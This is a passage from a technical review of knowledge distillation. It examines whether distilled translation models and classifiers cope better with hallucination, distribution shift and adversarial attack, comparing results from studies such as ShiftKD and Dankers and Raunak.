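The simplest explanation is that the student had extra training, since it started from the weights of an already trained model. Müller and colleagues did not train the baseline for a second round on the human translations, so their results can't separate the effect of the teacher's translations from the effect of the additional updates.

Libovický (2019), in *Machine Translation Weekly 19*, found the result puzzling. A student trained only on its teacher's output should be unable to learn anything new, and if the teacher hallucinates, the student should learn to hallucinate too. But the student probably saw few hallucinations during training, because the teacher translated only its own training text, which was medical, and it hallucinated in just 2% of cases even on unseen medical text. This explains why distillation need not do harm, but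 it doesn't explain why distillation helped.

Distillation may act as a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A teacher's translations are more uniform than those of human translators, who render the same phrase in many ways. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (Gordon and Duh, 2019) treats the teacher's translations as additional training data with a similar regularising effect.

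The results for label smoothing, which softens the labels without a teacher, fit this explanation. In Wang and Sennrich's experiments, it raised average BLEU on unfamiliar German–English domains from 9.7 to 11.2, but hallucinations fell only from 35% to 33%. They concluded that label smoothing improves aspects of translation other than hallucination. Distillation raised BLEU by 1.4 and reduced hallucinations by the same two percentage points. Its gains could therefore come from general regularisation, without any special information from the teacher.

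Exposure bias is another possible explanation. In ordinary training, a system predicts each word from the correct previous words, but in use it predicts from the words it has already generated, which may be wrong. A student trained on its teacher's output is trained to continue the kind of sentence beginnings that it will itself produce. The match is especially close at first because the student starts as a copy of the teacher.

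Wang and Sennrich reduced this mismatch directly with minimum risk training. The system samples four translations of each training sentence and learns to minimise their expected error:

Σ P̃(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Here P̃ is the system's probability for a sampled translation ỹ, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four samples add up to 1, and Δ is 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score against the reference y. When applied to a system with label smoothing, minimum risk training cut hallucinations on unfamiliar domains from 33% to 26% and left scores on medical text almost unchanged. Distillation likewise helped only on unfamiliar text. But minimum risk training scores each sample against a human translation, whereas distillation treats the teacher's output as correct, so a distilled system may still benefit from training on machine output without learning to avoid errors.

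Beam search could also affect the results. A wider beam considers more partial sentences, which gives the search more chances to keep a hallucination. In Wang and Sennrich's system with label smoothing, the hallucination rate on unfamiliar domains rose from 27% with a beam of 1 to 33% with 4 and 39% with 50, while BLEU rose from 10.6 to 11.2 and then fell to 9.4. Müller and colleagues translated their test sets with a beam of 10. A student with sharper probabilities might discard bad candidates sooner, so a wide beam might harm its translations less.

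Kim and Rush's results show that the gain from distillation can depend on search even when teacher and student are the same size. They fine-tuned an English–German system on its own candidate translations, choosing for each sentence the one closest to the human reference. This improved BLEU by 1.9 points with a beam of 1 but only 0.3 with a beam of 5. However, they tested on familiar text and used the references to choose candidates, whereas Müller and colleagues' student never saw the references. Testing that student and its teacher at several beam sizes would show how much of the 1.4 points depends on search.

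### Better translations, more hallucinations

Later studies examined the failures of sequence-level distillation more closely. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguished detached hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, from oscillatory ones, which also repeat the same phrase. In one detached example, the model translated a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by similar text.

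Raunak and colleagues also used an automatic detector to count likely hallucinations in training data before and after distillation. It flagged translations that matched their source poorly and either recurred for different sources or repeated phrases. It found 41 among about 160,000 human translations and 120 among the teacher's translations of the same sentences. The numbers are small, but they show that a teacher can add faults to data even while making it more uniform. The researchers did not train students on the teacher's translations.

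*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared distilled translation models with a baseline on five language pairs, using between 12 and 48 million sentence pairs for each. A large teacher translated the training sentences, and a smaller student trained on its translations. The baseline was the same size as the student and trained for the same number of steps, but on the original human translations.

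The students translated better than the baselines, both on the standard test sets and on poetry, which Dankers and Raunak chose because they expected it to differ from the training data. They had no reference translations for the poetry, so they used Comet-QE, a neural network that estimates quality from the source and the translation alone. On its 2022 version, the students' average lead over the baselines was about 1.2 points on poetry and 0.7 on the standard test sets for the same four language pairs. On the 2020 version, it was 0.3 on poetry and 1.5 on the standard test sets. It is therefore unclear whether the students' advantage grows or shrinks on unfamiliar text, and Dankers and Raunak caution against directly comparing these scores between domains.

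On the training sentences, the students also produced on average 31% more oscillatory hallucinations than the baselines, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across language pairs. The table shows the percentage of translations in which a two-word sequence occurred at least ten times without such repetition in the source. Each cell gives the student's percentage first, then the baseline's.

| Language pair | Training sentences | Web text | Poetry |
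|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.021 / 0.014 | 0.029 / 0.021 | 0.005 / 0.009 |
| German–English | 0.032 / 0.023 | 0.037 / 0.026 | 0.048 / 0.024 |
| Polish–English | 0.044 / 0.048 | 0.135 / 0.136 | not tested |
| English–Polish | 0.037 / 0.033 | 0.100 / 0.126 | 0.029 / 0.027 |
| French–German | 0.073 / 0.045 | 0.082 / 0.046 | 0.223 / 0.081 |

On poetry, the student's hallucination rate was nearly three times the baseline's for French–German and twice the baseline's for German–English, but lower for English–German, so distillation does not have a consistent effect on hallucination under this shift. All the rates are far below 1%, so these failures hardly affect average quality.

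Much of the increase came from how the teacher produced its translations. In the main experiments, it always chose the most probable next word (a beam of 1). Dankers and Raunak advised against using a beam of 1 for distillation. When they widened the beam for English–German and French–German, the students produced fewer oscillatory hallucinations than the baselines. However, the students still gave the same translation to five or more different source sentences far more often than the baselines did, which is a sign of a second kind of hallucination, where the output is detached from the source.

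Müller and colleagues used a beam of 10 for their teacher, so the rise in oscillatory hallucinations probably does not apply to their student. The two experiments differ in other ways too:

| | Müller and colleagues | Dankers and Raunak |
|---|---|---|
| Student's size | Same as the teacher | Smaller than the teacher |
| Student's starting weights | The teacher's | Not the teacher's |
| Teacher's beam | 10 | 1, with wider beams in further tests |
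| Training sentence pairs | 0.1 or 1.1 million | 12 to 48 million |
| Compared with | The teacher | A model of the student's size |
| Hallucinations found by | A human judge | Automatic counts of repetition |

A smaller student can gain from its teacher's greater capacity, but self-distillation lacks that source of improvement because the student and teacher are the same size. In one of their additional tests, which is closer to self-distillation, Dankers and Raunak trained a larger English–German student with the dimensions of a standard large Transformer, apparently the same size as its teacher. It translated better than the teacher but hallucinated more. This supports the idea that a student can outdo a teacher of its own size, although the training and test text came from similar sources.

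Distillation also affected what the systems memorised. Dankers and Raunak counted how often a model reproduced a complete training translation after seeing at most three-quarters of the source sentence. These cases made up a 57% larger share of all exactly reproduced translations in students than in baselines, even though only 18.4% of the original human translations had reached the students through the teacher's output.

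Memorisation may affect robustness to small changes. In their earlier work, Raunak and colleagues found that adding a single common word to the beginning of a source sentence completely changed the translation for 51 of the 100 training sentences that a system had memorised most strongly, and for 1 of 100 others. They measured memorisation differently, by how much worse a system translated a sentence when it was missing from the training data. The two results together still raise the possibility that sequence-level distillation makes a translation system more sensitive to small perturbations, the opposite of what a defence should do. Running the added-word test on distilled students would settle whether it does.

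The same students did better than their teachers and the baselines on another part of the training data, the sentence pairs whose human translations were poor or mismatched. The teachers had replaced many of those translations with better ones, and the students' translations were better still. Cleaner training data may therefore also have contributed to the gain that Müller and colleagues found, if their medical corpus contained many such pairs.

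How much a student benefits depends on how well its teacher translates the training sentences. Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned their teachers on 500,000 examples that the teachers already translated confidently, matching the human translations almost exactly. The students' oscillatory hallucinations then fell by 59% on average, with hardly any change in translation quality. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a teacher that was especially poor at translating from English into Bambara, a West African language. Students that learned from ten of its Bambara translations per sentence hallucinated more than students that learned from one.

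## Does ordinary distillation help classifiers under distribution shift?

Ordinary distillation usually makes a small classifier more accurate on unfamiliar data, but much of the gain seems to come from a larger and more accurate teacher, which defensive distillation does not use. There is much less evidence of a gain when teacher and student are the same size. In the clearest test of such a pair, the gains were about half a percentage point or less.

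### The ShiftKD benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test with ShiftKD, a benchmark they released in 2023 and revised in 2025. It covers more than 30 methods, including ways to distill a network and to change the training images. The main teacher is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and the student is the 18-layer ResNet-18. Plain distillation uses both soft and hard labels, as Hinton and colleagues did.

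Three of the five datasets mainly test diversity shift: PACS, OfficeHome (65 kinds of everyday object in four styles) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). The other two, ColorMNIST (a version of Colored MNIST) and CelebA-Blond, test correlation shift. In CelebA-Blond, the network classifies photographs of celebrities by gender, and the link between gender and blond hair differs between training and test images. The table gives accuracy on the unfamiliar data.

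| Dataset | Teacher | Student, no distillation | Student, plain distillation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.59% | 75.99% | 81.12% | 5.13 |
| OfficeHome | 70.74% | 63.47% | 65.44% | 1.97 |
| DomainNet | 38.80% | 34.42% | 37.50% | 3.08 |
| CelebA-Blond | 84.74% | 83.91% | 84.55% | 0.64 |
| ColorMNIST | 11.93% | 11.01% | 12.86% | 1.85 |

Distillation raised accuracy on all five datasets, but the gains on the two with correlation shift, CelebA-Blond and ColorMNIST, are weak evidence. Over three runs, the distilled student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.38 points on CelebA-Blond and 1.15 on ColorMNIST. If the undistilled student's accuracy varied as much, both gains are only about twice their standard error, while the gain on PACS is nearly ten times its standard error. The other ColorMNIST experiment, which used invariant risk minimisation, showed almost no gain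 from an ordinary teacher.

ColorMNIST has only two classes, so guessing would give 50%. A gain of two points, to 12.86%, does not make the student usable.

Other choices mattered more than distillation. Without pretraining on ImageNet, average accuracy on PACS fell from 81.1% to 38.2%. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam, another common optimiser, reduced it to 61.6%.

#### Do soft labels backfire?

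Zhang and colleagues conclude that "dark knowledge", the information that soft labels carry about the wrong classes, is useful on familiar data but "has the opposite effect under distribution shift". They worry that the student copies the teacher's reliance on style or background.

The paper's main results do not support the general claim that soft labels do harm under shift, since the distilled student scored higher than the undistilled one on every dataset. The paper also ends by recommending distillation to anyone who needs a small, robust model.

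A weaker claim, that soft labels help less under shift than on familiar data, could still be true. Testing it would require the students' accuracy on the training domains, but the paper's tables report accuracy only on unfamiliar domains. Without the training-domain results, we also cannot tell whether distillation made the student less sensitive to the shift or simply better at the task.

### A better teacher or a better way of training?

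On four of the five datasets, the distilled student's accuracy lies between those of the undistilled student and the teacher, as one would expect if the teacher had passed on part of its higher accuracy. On PACS, the teacher was 6.6 points more accurate than the undistilled student. A teacher with the student's own architecture would be about as accurate as the undistilled student, so it would have little added accuracy to pass on. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) also notes that a student's performance depends largely on the quality of its teacher.

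Zhang and colleagues repeated the PACS test with other student models. The table gives the change in each model's accuracy from distillation, in percentage points.

| Student | Parameters (millions) | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.35 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.29 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| WRN-16-2 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −7.1 | −0.7 |
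| WRN-40-2 | 2.26 | 3.5 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| MobileNet-S | 0.93 | 4.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| MobileNet-L | 2.98 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The main experiment used the student that gained most. The average gain across all six students is only 1.4 points, and both WRNs (small but wide residual networks) lost accuracy. The largest gain and the largest loss were both on sketches, so soft labels can reduce accuracy under shift.

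ResNet-34 is nearly as large as its teacher (about 24 million parameters) and gained only 0.8 points, which fits the idea that the gain depends on the teacher's advantage over the student. But the smallest student got worse even though it had more to gain in principle, so a student may also be too small to benefit from its teacher.

A better teacher does not guarantee a better student either. On PACS, a ResNeXt-50 teacher scored 83.3%, slightly more than the related ResNet-50, but its ResNet-18 student scored only 78.8%. On CelebA-Blond, the ResNeXt's student scored 85.64%, higher than its teacher's 84.32%. The researchers suggest that distillation suppressed some of the teacher's misleading cues.

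They also tested invariant risk minimisation on OfficeHome. The teacher trained this way reached 70.29%, against 70.23% for an ordinary one, and their students reached 64.91% and 64.75% respectively. The method hardly improved the teacher, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether robustness passes from teacher to student.

#### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar data

Two other studies report accuracy on both kinds of data. In *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) trained six students on CIFAR-100, both with hard labels alone and with ordinary distillation at a temperature of 4. They tested them on clean images and on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as noise and blur to the test images. The corruption error in the table is for the most severe level. Researchers normally express corruption error relative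 to the errors of a reference network, so a one-point difference in it is not a one-point difference in accuracy.

| Teacher and student | Clean accuracy, hard labels | Clean accuracy, distilled | Corruption error, hard labels | Corruption error, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 78.79% | 80.22% | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 73.33% | 74.74% | 95.9 | 93.7 |
| ResNet-32×4, ResNet-8×4 | 71.90% | 73.32% | 99.6 | 98.1 |
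| WRN-40-2, WRN-40-1 | 71.49% | 73.38% | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| VGG-13, VGG-8 | 71.10% | 73.68% | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| WRN-40-2, ShuffleNet-V2 | 63.26% | 66.72% | 88.5 | 86.9 |

Distillation helped every student on both clean and severely corrupted images. It removed 5% to 9% of the errors on clean images, but lowered the corruption error by only 1% to 2%.

The pattern is similar for text. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2023) studied language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained models on SNLI, whose sentences all come from one genre, and tested them on MNLI, which has ten others. MNLI divides these into "matched" and "mismatched" sets of five genres each, but both sets are new to a model trained on SNLI.

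The smallest student, TinyBERT, has 4.4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for its teacher, BERT. Distillation raised the student's accuracy by 2.1 points on SNLI, 1.6 on the matched genres and 2.2 on the mismatched ones. The gains were similar on familiar text and unfamiliar genres, so distillation hardly changed the accuracy gap between them.

### Teachers and students of the same size

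Stacey and Rei also ran self-distillation on the same task, distilling BERT into another BERT and DeBERTa, a stronger model, into another DeBERTa. Of these tests, this is the closest to defensive distillation. The table gives accuracy on the unfamiliar genres.

| Model and test set | No distillation | One teacher | Several teachers, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, matched | 74.97% | 75.50% | 75.98% |
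| BERT, mismatched | 75.01% | 75.42% | 75.90% |
| DeBERTa, matched | 84.56% | 84.83% | 85.29% |
| DeBERTa, mismatched | 84.78% | 85.24% | 85.52% |

With one teacher, the gains range from 0.27 to 0.53 points. Each is an average over ten runs and all are positive, so a small real effect is plausible. However, the researchers did not test whether the gains over the undistilled model could be due to chance. Their significance tests were for a further method that adds generated text.

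Stacey and Rei's procedure also differs from defensive distillation in ways that could account for the gain. The student trains first on the correct labels and then on the teacher's probabilities, so it receives extra training. Müller and colleagues' translation experiment has the same weakness. Stacey and Rei also used the correct labels to exclude any teacher prediction that was both wrong and gave the correct class no more probability than the student did. Defensive distillation does not filter out the teacher's mistakes. They also did not raise the temperature, and they minimised the squared difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities instead of the cross-entropy.

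Averaging several teachers gave larger gains, between 0.73 and 1.01 points. An average of several models is usually more accurate than any one of them, so this again suggests that a student gains more from better labels than from distillation itself.

Self-distillation can help by reducing the effect of wrong training labels, a benefit unrelated to distribution shift. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) reports an experiment with 10% of the labels corrupted in which the teacher reached 77.01% accuracy and the student 79.33%. In another experiment with the same share corrupted, the student gained only 0.10 points. A student might therefore do better than its teacher on a new domain because the teacher had smoothed over errors in the original labels, even if the change of domain affected both networks equally.

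#### Equal accuracy on clean images

Another way to separate robustness from general accuracy is to compare two students that are equally good on familiar data. One result in Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, comes close to this. They distilled several large networks into a small MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100. The student learned only from the teacher's probabilities, as in defensive distillation, but it saw blends of training images instead of the images themselves. This technique, mixup, combines two images xᵢ and xⱼ using a random weight λ between 0 and 1:

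x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

The weakest teacher, ConvNeXt-Tiny, classified 81.96% of clean test images correctly. Its student reached 81.10%, and the baseline student, trained without a teacher, reached 81.05%. On corrupted images, however, the distilled student averaged 54.8% accuracy across six corruptions and five levels of severity, compared with 51.7% for the baseline.

The distilled student's advantage was about 10 points for reduced contrast, 6 for Gaussian noise, 4 for motion blur, 3 for fog and 1 for JPEG compression. On pixelated images, the student was about 5 points worse.

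This result is the best sign here that a distilled classifier can be less sensitive to some shifts, because higher clean accuracy cannot explain it. But the teacher is still a much larger network, pretrained on ImageNet, and may have passed on its own resistance to corruption. Mixup could also be responsible. The paper describes the baseline as trained with mixup in one place and without it in another. If the baseline was trained without mixup, the comparison measures the combined effect of mixup and distillation. Medina and colleagues attribute the gains on fog and contrast to mixup, because blending two photographs produces similar smooth changes.

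### Temperature and calibration

A high temperature enlarges the student's logits in defensive distillation but not in ordinary distillation. In ordinary distillation, the teacher trains at T = 1, so its logits have their normal size. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities at T = 10 also matches those logits, apart from a constant that does not affect the softmax, so its outputs at T = 1 are no more extreme than the teacher's. In defensive distillation, the teacher also trains at a high temperature, which enlarges its logits, and the student copies them.

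Medina and colleagues varied the temperature from 2 to 10, but tested the results only on clean images. They also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, a well-calibrated network gets 80% right. The expected calibration error sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

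Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. A lower value is better.

| Teacher | Accuracy, T = 2 | Accuracy, T = 10 | Calibration error, T = 2 | Calibration error, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 86.30% | 85.42% | 2.03% | 1.75% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.80% | 85.47% | 3.15% | 1.59% |
| ResNet152V2 | 84.10% | 83.51% | 4.96% | 3.70% |
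| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.10% | 79.77% | 3.64% | 6.72% |

A higher temperature slightly lowered the accuracy of all four students. Medina and colleagues write that it consistently improved calibration, but calibration worsened for the student of ConvNeXt-Tiny. That student was already underconfident at T = 2, with an average confidence of 77.5% and an accuracy of 81.1%. At T = 10, its confidence fell to 73.1%. Softer labels improved calibration only for the students that were overconfident.

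Stacey and Rei ran a small test of temperature on shifted data, though they do not describe it that way. In one variant, they raised each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 0.9 and rescaled them to add up to 1. This is the same as dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. TinyBERT's accuracy rose from 57.69% to 57.71% on the mismatched genres and from 55.82% to 55.83% on the matched ones. Such a slight softening evidently makes no difference, but defensive distillation uses much higher temperatures, from 20 to 100.

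None of these studies compared high and low distillation temperatures on a new domain. Xuan and colleagues varied the temperature, tested on corrupted images and found gains of up to three points, but they trained on hard labels without a teacher. It is therefore unknown whether a high temperature and soft labels together would do better than either alone.

Calibration under shift has received somewhat more attention. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) tested a ShuffleNet student on CIFAR-100 images with snow, frost and two kinds of blur. On snow and frost, the student distilled with mixup was more accurate and better calibrated than the teacher, the undistilled student or a student trained with plain distillation. Cutout, which blacks out part of each training image, did not work well because severe corruption on top of the missing regions left the student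 too little information.

Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate students also tended to be better calibrated on the shifted test data. But calibration on held-out images from the training domains was only weakly related to accuracy on the new domain. A student that is well calibrated before deployment may therefore be inaccurate on new domains afterwards.

These results do not apply directly to defensive distillation, which enlarges the logits and so makes a network extremely confident at T = 1. This confidence would be more misleading on data from a new domain, where the network makes more mistakes. Rescaling the logits after training could reduce the problem.

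### Resistance to attack without resistance to shift

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, measured both kinds of robustness on the same distilled students. They used Office-31, a set of about 4,100 images of 31 kinds of office object. Some are product pictures from Amazon's website, and the rest were taken with a cheap webcam or a good digital camera. They distilled at a temperature of 10.

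All the networks in the next table were trained on Amazon pictures. The attack figure is the average accuracy under seven attacks, each at its stronger setting. One of the seven, salt-and-pepper noise, uses no gradients.

| ResNet-18 student | Amazon | Under attack | Salt-and-pepper attack | Webcam | Digital camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 89.32% | 22.27% | 31.67% | 64.15% | 60.84% |
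| ResNet-34 teacher | 90.04% | 69.80% | 61.57% | 62.52% | 63.25% |
| ResNet-50 teacher | 90.39% | 65.94% | 49.11% | 57.99% | 57.63% |
| ResNet-152 teacher | 90.04% | 70.62% | 53.74% | 58.49% | 62.25% |

The distilled students were about three times as accurate under attack, but they were not reliably more accurate on new domains. All three did worse on webcam pictures. On pictures from the digital camera, two did slightly better and one did worse.

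Gradient masking could explain part of the resistance, but it cannot explain the gain against salt-and-pepper noise, which doesn't use gradients. Some of the students' resistance to small changes may therefore be real. The soft labels may not be the cause, though, because Shen and colleagues also trained the students with a different learning-rate schedule and a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.001. The attacks were also very small, and some changed each pixel by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1/255.

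Across all six combinations of training and test domain, the undistilled ResNet-18 averaged 68.76% accuracy on the new domain, and the distilled students averaged 70.25%, 68.58% and 69.05%. A ResNet-34 student did slightly worse on the new domain with distillation (71.24%) than without it (72.34%), but its average accuracy on held-out images from the training domains rose from 91.50% to 92.62%.

The gains on familiar images are hard to interpret because the held-out set is small, with roughly 280 images for Amazon, 80 for the webcam and 50 for the digital camera. With the ResNet-34 teacher, the ResNet-18 student's average gain of two points is about five more correct answers.

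#### Distillation compared with other ways of shrinking a network

Shen and colleagues tested two other compression methods, pruning and quantisation. Pruning removes the parts of a large network that seem least important and then retrains what is left. Quantisation keeps the whole network but stores its weights and intermediate values with less precision, in this case 8 bits instead of 32.

Pruned networks did much worse on new domains than distilled ones. A ResNet-50 pruned to the size of a ResNet-18 averaged 61.79%, and a ResNet-152 pruned to that size averaged 41.80%, while the distilled versions stayed close to 69%. This suggests that distillation is a better way to make a small network than pruning, but a ResNet-18 trained directly did about as well as the distilled ones.

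Quantisation lowered accuracy on new domains by only about 1.2 points, so Shen and colleagues recommend it. But the comparison is uneven because quantisation leaves the architecture intact. A quantised ResNet-152 takes up 58 megabytes, more than the 43 of an ordinary ResNet-18.

The quantised networks are also a clear example of apparent robustness. Under a strong version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 0%, while the quantised one scored 87.90%, almost the same as its score on unaltered images. Shen and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. On webcam pictures, the quantised network scored 63.02%, slightly below the original's 63.77%.

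### How closely do students follow their teachers on unfamiliar data?

In practice, no student copies its teacher perfectly, even on familiar data. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Stanton and others attributed this to difficulties in training and the choice of images used for distillation. Stanton and others also found that matching the teacher more closely does not always make a student more accurate.

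The mismatch between teacher and student grows on unusual inputs. Medina and colleagues measured it as Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the student of ConvNeXt-Large, the divergence was 0.039 on real images and 0.320 on blended ones. For the other three students, it was 4 to 20 times as large on blends as on real images, although the students had trained on blends. The students' probabilities also changed more evenly than their teachers' as one image faded into another.

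Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) ran a more practical test in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, leaving whole groups out of the training data. In one task, the student learned to tell men from women using only pictures of young blond women and older men who were not blond. In another, it learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using only pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The test sets included the missing groups, such as blond men and waterbirds on land.

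The teacher was a large version of CLIP, a model trained on many images and their captions. Its accuracy on even the hardest group was 91.89% for faces and 93.80% for birds. Students that learned only from its probabilities on the biased training images reached 53.44% and 12.97%. Almost all the disagreements between teacher and student fell in the missing groups: 96% for faces and 94% for birds, though those groups made up only half of the bird test images.

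Distilling from the robust teacher gave no visible advantage over training on hard labels. For faces, a student trained on hard labels scored 57.84% on its hardest group, slightly more than the distilled student, though both figures varied by several points between runs. In a third task, recognising sports in unfamiliar places, students scored 38.43% with hard labels and 37.69% with distillation.

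A student may not learn the teacher's rule, because a different rule can agree with it on every training image. If all the women in those images are blond and none of the men are, judging by hair colour gives the same answers as judging by the face. The teacher correctly judges by the face, but its probabilities on those images do little to make the student do the same. In defensive distillation, the teacher may itself use the wrong rule.

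Making the student imitate more of the teacher's internal workings does not solve the problem either. Of the 15 more elaborate distillation methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, none had a higher average accuracy over the five datasets than plain distillation, and three did worse than no distillation at all. Copying one of the teacher's first three groups of layers lowered the student's accuracy on PACS from 81.1% to between 71.7% and 75.7%, while copying the last group raised it to 82.1%. Early layers respond to details such as texture, which change with the style of a picture, while later layers represent something closer to the object's identity.

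### Changing the training data

If teacher and student differ mainly on inputs missing from the training set, an obvious remedy is to supply such inputs. Popp and colleagues do this with ConfiG, which uses an image generator to alter training pictures. With t for the teacher's probability of the intended class and f for the student's, it searches for a picture x that minimises

f(x)² + (1 − t(x))²

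The sum is small when the teacher is confident of the intended class and the student is not. For a student that relies on hair colour, the search might produce a picture of a man with blond hair. The researchers then train a new student on a mixture of real and generated pictures, using the teacher's labels.

Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 53.44% to 88.15% for faces and from 12.97% to 39.50% for birds. The simpler approach of stronger cropping, flipping and mixup, without generated images, raised the bird accuracy nearly as much, to 37.20%. Adding ConfiG to these changes raised it to 51.57%.

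Stacey and Rei took the same approach with text. They prompted GPT-3, a large language model, to write 47,955 sentence pairs in the style of four of MNLI's genres, and used the teacher's probabilities as labels. TinyBERT's accuracy rose from 55.82% to 57.17% on the matched set, which contains those four genres, and from 57.69% to 59.94% on the mismatched set, which contains none of them. When the generated pairs instead carried the labels GPT-3 had been prompted to write for, accuracy on both sets fell below that of a student trained without distillation. The teacher's soft labels helped here because they applied to new inputs. Defensive distillation lacks this advantage because it reuses the original training inputs.

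Training that helps a student under one kind of shift can hurt it under another. In a second method, Stacey and Rei gave more weight to training examples that the student had misclassified. This raised accuracy from 60.02% to 65.94% on SNLI-hard, which tests correlation shift with questions on which common shortcuts fail, but lowered it by almost two points on the new genres, which test diversity shift.

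Raza and colleagues try to suppress shortcuts without new data. They save a copy of the teacher 15% of the way through its training. Networks tend to learn textures and background colours first, so the researchers treat features that are strong in the early copy and weaker in the finished teacher as likely shortcuts. Their method, anti-shortcut distillation, moves the student's internal features towards the finished teacher's and away from the early copy's.

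Compared with plain distillation, it lowered the corruption error for five of the six students, but only by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and raised it by 0.5 for the sixth. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Training students to imitate the early copy had a much larger effect, raising the corruption error for five of the six by 4 to 7 points. This increase may reflect poor teaching more than shortcuts, since those students were also worse on clean images. The ResNet-18 student of an early teacher reached only 73.94% accuracy on clean images, compared with 80.22% after plain distillation and 78.79% with no teacher.

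## Do networks trained to resist adversarial examples cope better with natural shift?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more accurate on some kinds of shifted data, such as noisy images and sometimes drawings, but less accurate on others, such as foggy images and objects on unusual backgrounds. Adversarially trained networks resist strong attacks, unlike distilled ones, so they are a better test of whether resistance to attack helps under distribution shift.

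### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within a small distance. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, write this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min_θ E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

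Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and E is the average over training images x with labels y. The inner maximum is an attack, usually projected gradient descent, which searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The two steps alternate, so the network always trains against attacks on its current weights.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, describe adversarial training as a leading defence. One network in their comparison classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. But networks with this resistance are usually less accurate on unaltered images, which complicates any test of robustness to shift.

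### The clean-accuracy baseline

A network that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate on shifted data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why this matters with two example networks. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

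A method can also reduce the accuracy lost under shift by making the network worse on familiar data, so a smaller loss can be misleading. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports this for methods meant to improve robustness on tabular data. These methods narrowed the accuracy gap by lowering accuracy on familiar data, without raising it on shifted data.

Taori and colleagues therefore use two measures. Effective robustness, ρ, compares a network f with ordinary networks that have the same clean accuracy:

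ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy that the trend among ordinary networks predicts. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) writes the trend as a straight line on the logit scale:

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

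The numbers w and b come from fitting the line to the ordinary networks. The second measure, relative robustness (τ), is the change in accuracy on the shifted data when a special training method replaces the ordinary one.

Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Suppose a network scores 76% on standard images and 64% on shifted ones, and adversarial training changes these figures to 62% and 52%. If ordinary networks that score 62% on standard images typically score 49% on shifted ones, effective robustness is +3 points but relative robustness is −12. The adversarially trained network loses less accuracy under the shift than ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy, but the original network is the better choice because it is more accurate on both sets of images. A useful method needs positive values on both measures.

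### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

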